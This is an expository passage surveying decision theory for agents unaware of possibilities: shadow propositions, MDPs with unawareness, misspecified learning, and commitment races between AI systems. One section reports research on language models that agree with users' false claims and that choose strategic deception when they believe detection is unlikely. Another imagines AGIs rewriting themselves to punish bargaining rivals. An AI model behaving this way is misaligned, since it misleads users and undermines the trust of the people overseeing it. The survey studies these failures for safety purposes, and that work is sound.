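The probability that the tank is empty has fallen from 0.9 to 0.75, and the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, although nobody has told the agent anything about the tank. Reverse Bayesianism forbids this change because the agent already had both "empty" and "not empty" in mind.

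The shadow also provides a probability that the line is open. Suppose that u2 consists of two states, one with probability 0.2 where x is false and one with probability 0.1 where x is true, and that x is false in u3. After the discovery, the agent gives an open line a probability of 0.25 and the safety precondition (an empty tank and a closed line) a probability of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The agent was 90 per cent sure of everything it knew to check, but is now only 50 per cent sure that opening the hatch is safe. A reverse Bayesian could reach the same 0.5, but only by dividing the original 0.9 between an open and a closed line.

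The odds that the tank is empty change because an empty tank is correlated with the agent having missed something. If the two were independent, discarding u1 would not change the odds, and the ratio rule would hold. In the extreme case, where the tank is empty in every state with a shadow, the agent becomes certain that it is empty just by becoming aware of q.

A reverse Bayesian could object that this agent has learned something. When the agent becomes aware of a single new proposition, it keeps exactly the states where "there is something I am unaware of" is true. The agent could already express that sentence and had given it a probability of 0.4, so discarding u1 is ordinary conditioning. This objection seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, because reverse Bayesianism is meant for an agent that becomes aware of something without learning anything else, which a suspicious agent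 can hardly do. The ratio rule may still be useful for suspicious agents, however. Karni and Vierø (2014) model agents who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a utility to such consequences although there may be none. Karni and Vierø describe the result as keeping the flavour of reverse Bayesianism.

Shadows also let us distinguish Mahtani's two cases. Suppose you give a probability of 0.1 to the coin having some feature you have never thought of, and this has nothing to do with how it lands. After you hear of Stonehenge, your probability for heads is still 0.5. Now suppose you give 0.1 to someone else living in the flat, in which case all three people are equally likely to be singing. Your probability that the landlord is singing starts at about 0.48 and falls to a third when you learn that someone else does live there. But this agent differs slightly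 from Mahtani's, who thought the only possible tenant was Bob.

When there are several agents, Halpern and Piermont treat the discovery as private, much like private considering. In one of their examples with two agents, the model grows from three states to eight, mainly to keep track of the other agent's outdated beliefs.

### A discovery the agent had ruled out

If the agent gave probability zero to the states consistent with a discovery, step 2 would require dividing by zero. Halpern and Piermont then place no constraint on the agent's new beliefs, just as the standard formula for conditioning is undefined when an agent learns something it had thought impossible.

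The original unaware agent at the hatch is in this position. It has never suspected that it has missed anything, so when someone explains the feed line, the model allows it to adopt any credences about the tank and the line. The model therefore does not constrain the agent that is most surprised, whereas Karni and Vierø's rule would at least preserve the ratios between its old credences.

An agent can also be surprised by how many discoveries it makes. If none of its states has more than one shadow but it becomes aware of two new atomic propositions at once, the rule again imposes no constraint.

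A less obvious difficulty with the worked case is that the discovery makes the agent certain that it is aware of everything, because q has replaced the only shadow. The agent had given this a probability of 0.6 beforehand. Any further discovery will now be one it had ruled out. Most people would probably suspect instead that there are further lines. To represent that suspicion, a modeller has to include states with several shadows from the start.

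### A restaurant's grade

An agent that makes another aware of something has to predict how the other will interpret it. Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with restaurants that health inspectors grade from A to F. If diners know about the grades, a restaurant with an A will display it. A restaurant with a B will then do the same, so that nobody mistakes its grade for a lower one, and so on down to F. Economists have used such arguments to claim that firms will disclose financial information voluntarily and that regulation is unnecessary.

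The argument fails if diners have never heard of the grades, because they cannot conclude anything from an empty window. In the paper's numerical example, a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the diner, depending on the restaurant's quality. The diner gives these values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so with no grade on display, a meal is worth 7/4 on average.

A restaurant of quality 3 always displays its grade, and one of quality 1 never has a reason to. For quality 2, the decision depends on which shadow proposition the diner replaces with the grade:

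- If the diner takes the grade to identify quality 2 exactly, a meal is worth 2 and disclosure raises its value.
- If the diner takes it to come from a pass-fail system in which qualities 1 and 2 both fail, the diner gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A meal is then worth 4/3, less than if the window had been empty.

So the middle restaurant may hide its grade even when the grade is better than the diner expects on average. Halpern and Piermont say that the owner must be confident enough that the grade will be read correctly before he reveals it. If he has to set one price, and the diner infers nothing from the price, he must be more than seven-eighths sure, because a price of 2 accepted seven times in eight brings in 7/4 on average, exactly what he would earn by hiding the grade.

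A warning at the hatch could go wrong in the same way. An operator who vaguely suspects that there is a harmless cooling pipe he doesn't know about may think "the second line is open" refers to that pipe, and so attach the new term to the wrong suspicion. To prevent this, the engineer who put up the label would need to know what the operator already suspected.

### Where the shadows come from

Halpern and Piermont leave the modeller to choose how many shadows an agent's states contain, how probable those states are and how the shadows are related to familiar propositions. If several shadows could stand for the new proposition, the modeller also chooses how to divide the probability between them. In one example, the agent considers only one state, with one true shadow and one false shadow. After becoming aware of a proposition, the agent can give it any probability from 0 to 1, depending on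 how likely it thinks each shadow is to be the one the proposition replaces.

Halpern and Piermont accept that the relative likelihood of two familiar propositions can therefore change arbitrarily. But once the modeller specifies the initial probabilities, the transition rule determines the odds on the tank, unless the agent discovers something it had ruled out. Piermont has also found conditions under which such a rule could have produced a given pair of old and new probabilities.

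Some of the initial probabilities may be measurable. Someone could ask the operator how likely he thinks it is that he has missed something about the tank, and how sure he would be that it was empty if he had. Neither question mentions a feed line, so neither gives him the concept, although both might make him more suspicious. Experience could inform his answers. As Steele and Stefánsson observe, people apparently learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to become aware of something new, even though they cannot predict what it will be.

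## When experience corrects the error and when it does not

Experience can make an agent suspect that it has missed something. If it keeps acting and observing the results, it may find the missing action or variable, or discover that one of its beliefs was false. But it will explore only if it suspects there is something to find, and evidence can lead it only to hypotheses it can consider. If the truth is not among them, the agent has what economists call a misspecified model, and it may collect data forever without correcting its mistake.

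### Discovering an action

Computer scientists usually model repeated choice as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. A policy specifies which action to take, given what has happened so far. A learning agent may have to estimate the probabilities and rewards by trial and error, but the standard model assumes the agent knows which actions it can take.

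In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop this assumption. Their agent is initially aware of only some of the states and actions. It has an "explore" action that leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. A video-game player might explore by pressing keys at random, and a mathematician by thinking about new proof techniques.

The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that exploring in a given state succeeds on attempt t, if j actions remain to be found there and every earlier attempt has failed. It may rise with t. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone, for example, has less surface left to search after each failure. It may also fall, as when a mathematician increasingly doubts that a proof exists.

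The model is meant for agents that suspect they are missing something. An agent with no such suspicion never explores, so the model would not help the original unaware agent at the hatch. Halpern and colleagues think missing states cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can then add it to its model. That is reasonable in a video game, but the operator at the hatch would reach the new state by having the accident.

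If exactly one action is missing, the chance that the agent still hasn't found it after T attempts is the product of the chances of failing on each attempt. The table gives three examples.

| D(1, t) | Chance of still missing the action after T attempts | Attempts needed for a 99 per cent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | (9/10)^T | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(T + 1) | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)) | no number is enough |

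The last row is Halpern and colleagues' own example. The agent knows that there is one state and two actions, that the familiar action gives reward r₁, and that the missing one gives a higher reward, r₂. It does not know what the missing action is. The chance of never finding it stays above one half however long the agent explores, so no policy can have an expected reward above the average of r₁ and r₂.

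In general, the agent can learn to act near-optimally if the discovery probabilities D(1, 1), D(1, 2) and so on have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee a reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. The theorem assumes at least two states and a missing action that could improve the reward. With a single state, the condition uses D(j, t) instead, where j is the number of missing actions.

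How quickly the sum grows determines how long this takes. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state the condition for learning in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem and the precision required. It is possible if and only if there are constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that, for every T,

D(1, 1) + … + D(1, T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂.

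The examples with probabilities 1/10 and 1/(t + 1) both meet this condition. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the agent can still learn, but it needs time exponential in 1/δ, where δ is the risk of failure it will accept.

### The URMAX algorithm

Halpern and colleagues prove the positive half of the result with an algorithm called URMAX. It extends RMAX, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm for agents that know all their actions. An RMAX agent assumes that any action it has not yet tried often enough in a state will earn the maximum reward forever, and it follows the best policy under that assumption. As a result, it either earns a near-optimal reward or soon tries something unfamiliar. Once it has tried an action K₁ times in a state, it replaces the assumption with the transition frequencies and rewards it has observed.

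URMAX treats exploring in much the same way:

1. The agent guesses the number of states N, the number of actions, the maximum reward, and how long a good policy takes to pay off.
2. It runs RMAX with "explore" as one of the actions. It explores K₀ times in each state, where K₀ is the smallest number of attempts whose discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ).
3. After K₀ attempts in a state, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so that it stops.
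4. If it finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it guessed, it abandons the run. Otherwise it follows the resulting policy for a long time.
5. It raises every guess by one and starts again.

The choice of K₀ ensures that if an action is missing in a state, all K₀ attempts fail with probability at most δ/4N. With two states, δ = 0.08 and a constant discovery probability of 1/10, K₀ is 47, slightly more than the 44 attempts in the table. The agent never knows whether its guesses are high enough, so the algorithm never stops. The long periods in step 4 keep the average reward high while the agent tests larger guesses.

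URMAX needs D as an input, but an agent that cannot describe what it is looking for would struggle to supply it. Halpern and colleagues interpret D as the agent's subjective estimate, but the proof uses it as the actual chance of success. An agent that overestimates D will stop exploring too soon.

Rong and colleagues apply the model to a humanoid robot with 20 joint motors that learns to walk. At the finer of their two levels of detail, the robot has 282,429,536,481 potential actions, most of which make it lose control and fall. They call an action useful if it moves the robot without a fall, and count the robot as aware of an action only once it has identified the action as useful. The robot found more than 80 useful actions. A teacher can speed up such a search by keeping the discovery probability above some fixed level, however many attempts have failed. The learning time then depends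 on the number of useful actions, which is far smaller than the number of potential actions.

### Discovering a variable

The agent at the hatch knows both of its available actions, opening the hatch and leaving it shut, but it is missing a variable. It cannot observe the second line, so it cannot detect why opening the hatch on an empty tank is sometimes safe and sometimes not.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) considers agents that are unaware of some variables as well as some actions. In a factored MDP, each state assigns values to a set of variables, and the agent learns which variables influence which others. In the paper's medical example, an agent prescribes a drug without knowing of a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. A senior pharmacologist then objects and mentions the trait.

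Their agent learns from an expert who knows the true problem, wants to help and is never wrong. The expert does not know what the agent currently believes and should not interrupt every mistake, so she offers a correction only when three conditions hold:

- Enough time has passed since her last advice.
- The agent's results are worse than the best possible by more than a set amount, or it has taken too long to finish the task.
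- A better action was available.

She then tells the agent that one action would have been better than another in the last step. This advice is deliberately vague. A full description of the situation might involve many variables the agent has never heard of. A description in familiar terms might be false, because the advice may not apply to every situation that fits the description. The agent can safely conclude only that the advice is right in some state that looks to it like the last one. It may also assume provisionally that the advice is right in every such state.

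Even vague advice can reveal that a variable is missing. Suppose the expert sees the agent open the hatch at w1, where the second line is open, and says it should have left the hatch shut. Later, at w2, the agent leaves the hatch shut, and she says it should have opened the hatch. The two situations look the same to the agent, since the tank is empty in both. Both pieces of advice can be right only if the situations differ in some way that the agent can't observe. The agent can work this out without the concept of a feed line, but someone still has to supply that concept.

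Innes and Lascarides combine this with two other kinds of advice and prove that the agent converges to near-optimal behaviour, whatever it was aware of at the start. In their experiments, the agent learned optimal behaviour on both small and large problems. It converged faster when it preserved information from before each discovery, as reverse Bayesianism also aims to do. The guarantee requires an expert who is aware of everything relevant. If the tank's designers had also overlooked the second line, nobody could give this advice.

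### The least-wrong hypothesis

An agent can have all the concepts it needs and still fail to learn because none of its hypotheses is true. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe where such an agent may end up. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the idea as a loop between learning and choice.

In the learning step, the agent settles on the hypothesis that best fits the results of its own actions. To measure the misfit for an action a, let Q(y|a) be the true probability of outcome y and Q_θ(y|a) the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. The misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

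Σ_y Q(y|a) ln(Q(y|a)/Q_θ(y|a)),

which is zero if the hypothesis predicts the right frequencies. The agent averages this over its actions, weighting each by how often it takes it. In the choice step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the hypothesis that fits best. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if always taking it leads the agent to a belief that recommends it. (If several hypotheses fit equally well, the belief may be any mixture of them.)

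Suppose an assistant can agree with a user's mistaken claim or correct it. Users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections, so correcting is better. But the assistant can consider only hypotheses in which agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ fits both rates.

| What the assistant always does | Approval it observes | Best-fitting θ | Approval it expects from agreeing | Approval it expects from correcting |
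|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 60% | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| correct | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

Agreeing and correcting are both equilibria. An assistant that always agrees sees exactly the approval rate it expects. It is mistaken about corrections, but it never makes any, so more data will only make it more confident.

An assistant that takes both actions sees evidence of its mistake but can't use it. If it agrees 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting θ is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. It then expects 50 per cent approval for either action, although its records show 60 per cent for agreeing and 90 per cent for the other action. Anyone who could consider other hypotheses would notice the discrepancy, but the assistant can only choose the least wrong of its own. If it agrees even slightly more than 80 per cent of the time, agreeing will be the better action under its best-fitting hypothesis.

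Some agents never settle on one action. Suppose users approve of only 20 per cent of agreements and 40 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.2 and switches to correcting. Always correcting then leads it to θ = 0.6, and it switches back to agreeing.

Esponda and Pouzo later introduced Berk–Nash rationalizability, which also covers this case. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is the best choice under some belief that fits the results of some mixture of actions from the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a self-justifying set. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under suitable conditions, all of a learning agent's long-run actions are rationalizable.

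### From equilibrium to misaligned AI

Xu and colleagues model sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They prove that correcting the user is the only rationalizable action exactly when users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreements less than half the time. An agent that knew both approval rates would correct users whenever the rate for corrections was higher. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a truthful answer.

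This example does not meet their practical test for misspecification, which is that for some action, every hypothesis has a positive misfit. Here θ = 0.6 fits the agreements perfectly and θ = 0.1 fits the corrections perfectly. The assistant's model is misspecified only in the more general sense that no single hypothesis fits both, which is the sense their theorem requires.

They model strategic deception differently. An honest action pays 10. A deceptive one pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught, so deception is worth it only if the risk of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100), or 0.45. The agent understands these payoffs but can consider only a limited range of risks. If the true risk is 0.7, it may behave in any of the following ways:

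| Risks the agent can consider | What it learns by deceiving | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | the risk is 0.1 | always deceives |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | the risk is 0.6 | honesty is stable, but deception is still rationalizable |
| 0.9 to 1 | the risk is 0.9 | always honest |

The overconfident agent expects to gain 80 from each deception but loses 40 on average, so it constantly sees evidence against its model, unlike the assistant that always agrees. The agent with the intermediate range can remain honest, but it then learns nothing about the risk of deception. If it believed deception was safe, it could keep that belief until it acted on it.

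Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in more than 30,000 trials with over 1.5 million interactions. In the sycophancy experiment, the user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, with probabilities that depended on its choice. The prompt included an instruction to maximise the score and a record of the last ten interactions. The experiment covered a ten-by-ten grid of probability pairs, with ten runs of 50 steps for each pair.

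The results broadly matched the theory. The median rate of agreement was close to zero when only corrections were likely to score, and close to one when only agreements were. When both were likely to score, the rate varied widely between runs. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both were unlikely to score.

In the deception experiment, system prompts gave the models one of the three ranges of belief in the table. Models with the overconfident prompt chose deception almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the intermediate prompt, deception became less common as the true risk increased, but it often continued when that risk was above 0.45.

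How far these results apply to real systems depends on several assumptions. The models' weights did not change during the experiments, and Xu and colleagues treat the text in the prompt as the agent's belief, citing work on in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. They also assume that training has led the models to confuse agreement with user satisfaction, but do not test whether the models' hypotheses have this form. A model that chooses AGREE because agreeing scores better may simply be following its instructions.

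The sycophancy results also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a misspecified model. A learner that could consider any pair of approval rates, but remembered only ten interactions, might get stuck on agreement because it had no recent record of corrections. A learner that switched actions after each failure would switch most often when both actions usually failed. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an agent that already knows both rates, so the experiment can't distinguish misspecification from too little exploration. The deception experiment shows that models persist in an attitude that a prompt gives them, but not that their architecture or training makes other beliefs impossible.

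Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an agent's possible beliefs as well as its rewards. They suggest, for example, a separate risk-assessment module whose estimate of the probability of failure cannot fall below a set minimum. The suggestion follows from their model, but the right minimum depends on the payoffs. A minimum of 0.5 is enough to prevent deception in the experiment. If the payoff for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would rise to 0.9 and the same agent might deceive.

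### Giving up a causal model

We might expect an agent that constantly sees evidence against its hypotheses to look for new ones. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models agents that do this, at least after a big enough surprise. The agent's hypotheses are causal models, sets of equations describing how each variable depends on others. The agent chooses an action, observes some of its effects and updates its beliefs. If it sees something that none of its current models could produce, it adopts fallback beliefs.

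Ordinary conditioning can't describe this change, because the observation had probability zero. The model therefore uses a conditional probability system, which specifies the agent's probabilities given any event, including events the agent had ruled out. These fallback beliefs are the modeller's description of how the agent will react, and the agent does not have to anticipate them.

A steady state is a belief and an action such that the action is optimal given the belief, and the results of the action leave the belief unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun rises after each prayer, so their belief survives. They could refute it by skipping one prayer, but they don't because they expect that to be a disaster.

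In another example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He doesn't consider that people might breed snakes to collect it. The formal version gives these results:

| | Snake population he expects | Actual population | Utility he expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | 2 | −1 | −5 |

The governor offers the bounty, sees a result that his model cannot explain and withdraws it. Halpern and colleagues note that he can be interpreted as either unaware of snake breeding or inattentive to it. His unawareness leads him to take the action that exposes it, whereas the tribe's belief keeps the tribe from taking the action that would expose that belief. But his recovery depends on his fallback beliefs, which are certain to be correct in this example. A governor who instead concluded that the bounty was too small might have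 doubled it.

When nothing is random and the truth is among the models the agent could fall back on, the agent's behaviour always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. The agent may still hold a false belief in that state, as the tribe does.

Randomness can prevent even this. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and in the other, these figures are reversed. If the agent keeps choosing right, it will see a success rate of about 50 per cent and come to believe that left is better. It will then switch to left, see the same success rate and come to believe that right is better, so it will go on switching for ever.

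The agent never gives up both models, because either could produce any finite sequence of successes and failures. The evidence becomes extremely improbable under both models but never impossible, and the agent falls back on other beliefs only when the evidence is impossible. The overconfident deceiver would also keep its error, since any number of failures in a row is possible at a risk of 0.1. Both agents could detect their error if they also checked how well their best hypothesis fitted the data overall. This check would not help the tribe, because its predictions are always correct.

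Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. For each action a, it has an estimate ξ(a) of the chance that the action will produce something it cannot foresee, and it assigns a value v* to such a discovery. The value of the action is ξ(a) × v*, plus (1 − ξ(a)) times the value the agent would calculate from its current models, allowing for later surprises.

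The tribe may suspect that it is missing something and still never try a morning without prayer. In the formal example, a day with prayer is worth 9 and a day without sunrise is worth 0. If each day counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, praying for ever is worth 90. Skipping one prayer and then resuming is worth 81, because the tribe expects no sunrise on the day it skips. Suppose the tribe thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that skipping a prayer will reveal something new, and that it would give up the suspicion if nothing did. It will skip one only if 0.1 × v* + 0.9 × 81 is more than 90, where v* is the value it assigns to the discovery. So v* must be above 171, nearly twice what the tribe expects from praying for ever.

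The model does not determine the value of v*, which would be critical for an agent at the hatch. Suspicion gives the agent a reason to open the hatch if it expects surprises to be valuable, and a reason to leave the hatch shut if it expects them to be harmful.

### Safety while the agent is learning

URMAX's guarantee is about the average reward after a certain time, so early disasters hardly affect it if the period is long enough. The algorithm's optimism makes such disasters likely, because it treats an action as the best possible until the agent has tried it K₁ times. Even with one state, a maximum reward of 1, a policy that yields its reward in one step and a margin of error of 0.1, the formula for K₁ gives 64,001 trials. K₁ also increases with the agent's guesses, so the agent will keep returning to actions that it already has good reason to avoid.

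The guarantee is even weaker if a mistake is irreversible. URMAX's standard of comparison is the reward a policy can earn from the worst possible starting state. Suppose one state is a wreck that the agent cannot escape and where it earns nothing. Since rewards in the model are never negative, every policy then has a value of zero by this standard, and an agent that destroys itself on its first move satisfies the guarantee.

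Rong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting their robot look for useful actions in simulation before performing them. This protects the robot from falls that the simulator predicts, but a simulator whose designers had not thought of the second feed line would show opening the hatch on an empty tank as safe.

An expert could prevent more accidents, but Innes and Lascarides' expert comments only after the agent has acted, and not after every mistake. Their agent also chooses a random action a fixed proportion of the time, so it may open the hatch even after learning that it shouldn't. For a dangerous action, the expert would need to be able to intervene beforehand and to tolerate no errors.

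Xu and colleagues define an AI system as safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe. This too is mainly a condition on long-run behaviour, so an assistant that meets it might still agree with a thousand false claims before learning to correct them.

Their pessimistic agent, by contrast, is honest from the first step without having to learn anything, because no belief it can hold would lead it to deceive. A similar restriction could protect the unaware agent at the hatch. If its estimate of the risk of harm from opening a hatch could never fall below some high minimum, it would leave this one shut without any concept of a feed line. But it would also keep the hatch shut when the second line was closed, and since it never opened a hatch, it would never learn that doing so could be safe. Someone who knew about the line would have to check it and then override the restriction.

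## Committing to a plan before awareness grows

An agent that has bound itself to a plan may not be able to abandon it after seeing the result, whereas the governor who offered a bounty for dead cobras could withdraw it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed which plan it wanted to commit to. They are mainly concerned with early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Competition could push such a system to commit before it has thought of something decisive, such as the other side's idea of a fair bargain, even if it would probably have thought of it eventually.

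### Why commit early?

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race to commit first between agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw away her wheel first, but they will crash if both do.

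An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in clock time. Learning about the other agent is therefore risky. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains. When they meet many years later, each finds the other's demands unacceptable, and neither can back down.

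Kokotajlo is not sure that this is a big problem. He considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AGI could commit itself far more easily, by altering its own code, and might care less about its reputation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI would avoid such races, but its author soon added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

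### Choosing a policy in advance

An "updateless" agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a policy that specifies what it will do in every situation it might meet, and then follows that policy. The policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but the agent does not use its observations to reconsider whether the policy was good. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to it.

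Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. He moves first, choosing his best response to Alice's policy, which he can predict perfectly. Alice sees whether he has swerved or dared (driven straight on) and then moves. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice decides only after seeing the predictor's move, she will swerve when he dares, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares. But if her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so he swerves and she gets 0.

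Now suppose there is another type of predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is, and that Alice gives this type probability c.

| Alice's policy | Against the ordinary type | Against the type that always dares | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving when dared is better if −1 > −10c, or c > 1/10. If c is 0.05, Alice's best policy is to dare, with an expected result of −0.5. If her opponent then dares, she can infer that he always dares, since an ordinary predictor would have swerved. An updateless Alice dares anyway and crashes. She accepts this risk because the same policy makes every ordinary predictor swerve.

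The type that always dares, which Macé and colleagues call "crazy", may be rational. He might prefer a crash to swerving, or he might have wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. In a more realistic negotiation, he might have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of.

### When Alice has not thought of the other type

Suppose Alice starts out aware only of the ordinary type. She chooses to always dare and is certain that her opponent will swerve, but he dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her aware of the type that always dares, although she might also suspect, for example, that she had misperceived his move.

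To represent this, they use a kind of game that Heifetz and others developed, which has a separate game tree for each level of awareness, much as the lattice model has separate state spaces. Alice's position in the game now depends on her awareness as well as on what she has seen. There are three possibilities:

- She sees him swerve and is aware only of the ordinary type.
- She sees him dare and is aware only of the ordinary type. This occurs only in her original picture of the game, because an actual dare makes her aware of the other type.
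- She sees him dare and is aware of both types.

A policy needs an action for each, so "always dare" becomes ddd, and dds is the policy of swerving only in the last case.

A closed-mindedly updateless Alice ignores her new awareness and sticks to ddd. An open-mindedly updateless Alice asks what prior she should have given the new type had she been aware of it from the start. She then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. If the prior should have been 0.5, ddd has an expected result of −5 and dds has −1, so she swerves. If it should have been 0.05, she keeps to her original plan and dares.

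Revising the prior in this way is different from conditioning on the dare. Alice uses the dare only as the source of a new concept, not as evidence about which type she faces. If she treated it as evidence, she would go back to swerving whenever anyone dared her.

Closed-mindedness keeps an agent consistent over time, but her original plan may leave out something important. It may even become impossible to follow, as when a board game player learns of a rule that forbids her next move. Macé and colleagues do not think this last difficulty is very serious, since such an agent could then become open-minded or follow the nearest possible plan.

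Suppose the unaware agent in the hatch example has committed to opening the hatch whenever the gauge shows an empty tank, and someone then tells it about the second feed line. A closed-minded agent will open the hatch anyway, while an open-minded one will ask whether it would have adopted the rule had it known about the line. Refusing to reconsider gains the agent nothing here, because the tank does not respond to predictions about what the agent will do. The argument for closed-mindedness applies only when the agent faces an opponent who responds to such predictions.

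### Making Alice aware in order to beat her

An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. Suppose he knows that, once she is aware of the type that always dares, she will give it a probability above 1/10. If he swerves, she never becomes aware of that type and gets her best result. If he dares, she becomes aware of it and swerves. So he dares, even though he is not the type she is worried about, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

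Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if two conditions both hold for some priors and some type of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policy the agent now thinks best does worse against that adversary than the one it thought best before, even by the agent's new standards. Alice meets both conditions. She can calculate that, against an ordinary predictor, ddd would have earned her 0 and dds earns her −1, but she still prefers dds because she does not know which type she is facing.

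Alice might therefore want two things from an updateless policy. One is ex-ante optimality, meaning that the policy is the best one as judged from the start of the game, using the prior she now endorses. The other is immunity to this kind of exploitation. If her revised value for c is above 1/10, she cannot have both, because only dds is optimal and only ddd is immune.

Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each:

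- An agent with ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness always revises its prior when its awareness grows, and follows the best available policy under the new prior.
- An agent with unexploitable open-minded updatelessness does the same unless this would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only policies that it accepted before its awareness grew.

They prefer the ex-ante optimal version. With a revised prior of 0.5, the unexploitable version lowers Alice's expected payoff from −1 to −5. It gains her 1 unit against an ordinary predictor but makes her crash into the other type, which she now thinks is just as likely. If she endorses her new prior and wants the best policy under it, she has to accept that an ordinary predictor will sometimes exploit her.

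### Is a commitment worth anything if the agent can revise it?

In the forum discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, the commenter Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in ordinary Chicken, where the point of committing is to convince the opponent that you won't swerve. Dagon argued that if Alice thinks her opponent may be irrational, she should include this in her probabilities from the start, and otherwise she should commit.

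The authors replied that open-minded Alice gives up value only to exploiters. Her policy has the highest expected value under the prior she thinks she should have had. They agreed that she should reserve some probability for a catch-all, and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But the catch-all would not determine what she should do once she had conceived of a specific new type.

This is a good reply to the claim that Alice should have had better probabilities, since she had never conceived of the other type. But Dagon is right that a commitment works by influencing opponents, and this could lead an open-minded agent to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. They don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to make this change. In a commitment race,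 the pressure to do so would be strongest early, when the agent was aware of the fewest possibilities.

Little is known about when agents keep making decisions the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent.

### A race to influence awareness

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo argued that the race would restart in another form. If agents revise their priors when they become aware of new strategies, each has a reason to commit to some outlandish strategy so that the others will take it into account and give in. He compared this to ordinary exploitation, in which someone learns that you give in to threats and so threatens you.

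The paper answered that Alice ends up no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start. A fully aware Alice with the same prior would also swerve when dared, and an ordinary predictor would also take advantage of this. Objecting to her swerving therefore means objecting to anyone swerving, however likely the dangerous type is. The paper added that open-mindedness removes one reason to hurry, because an agent no longer has to fear that thinking of more possibilities will spoil its commitments. It also gives other agents an incentive to reveal only what the agent would have wanted to know about at the outset.

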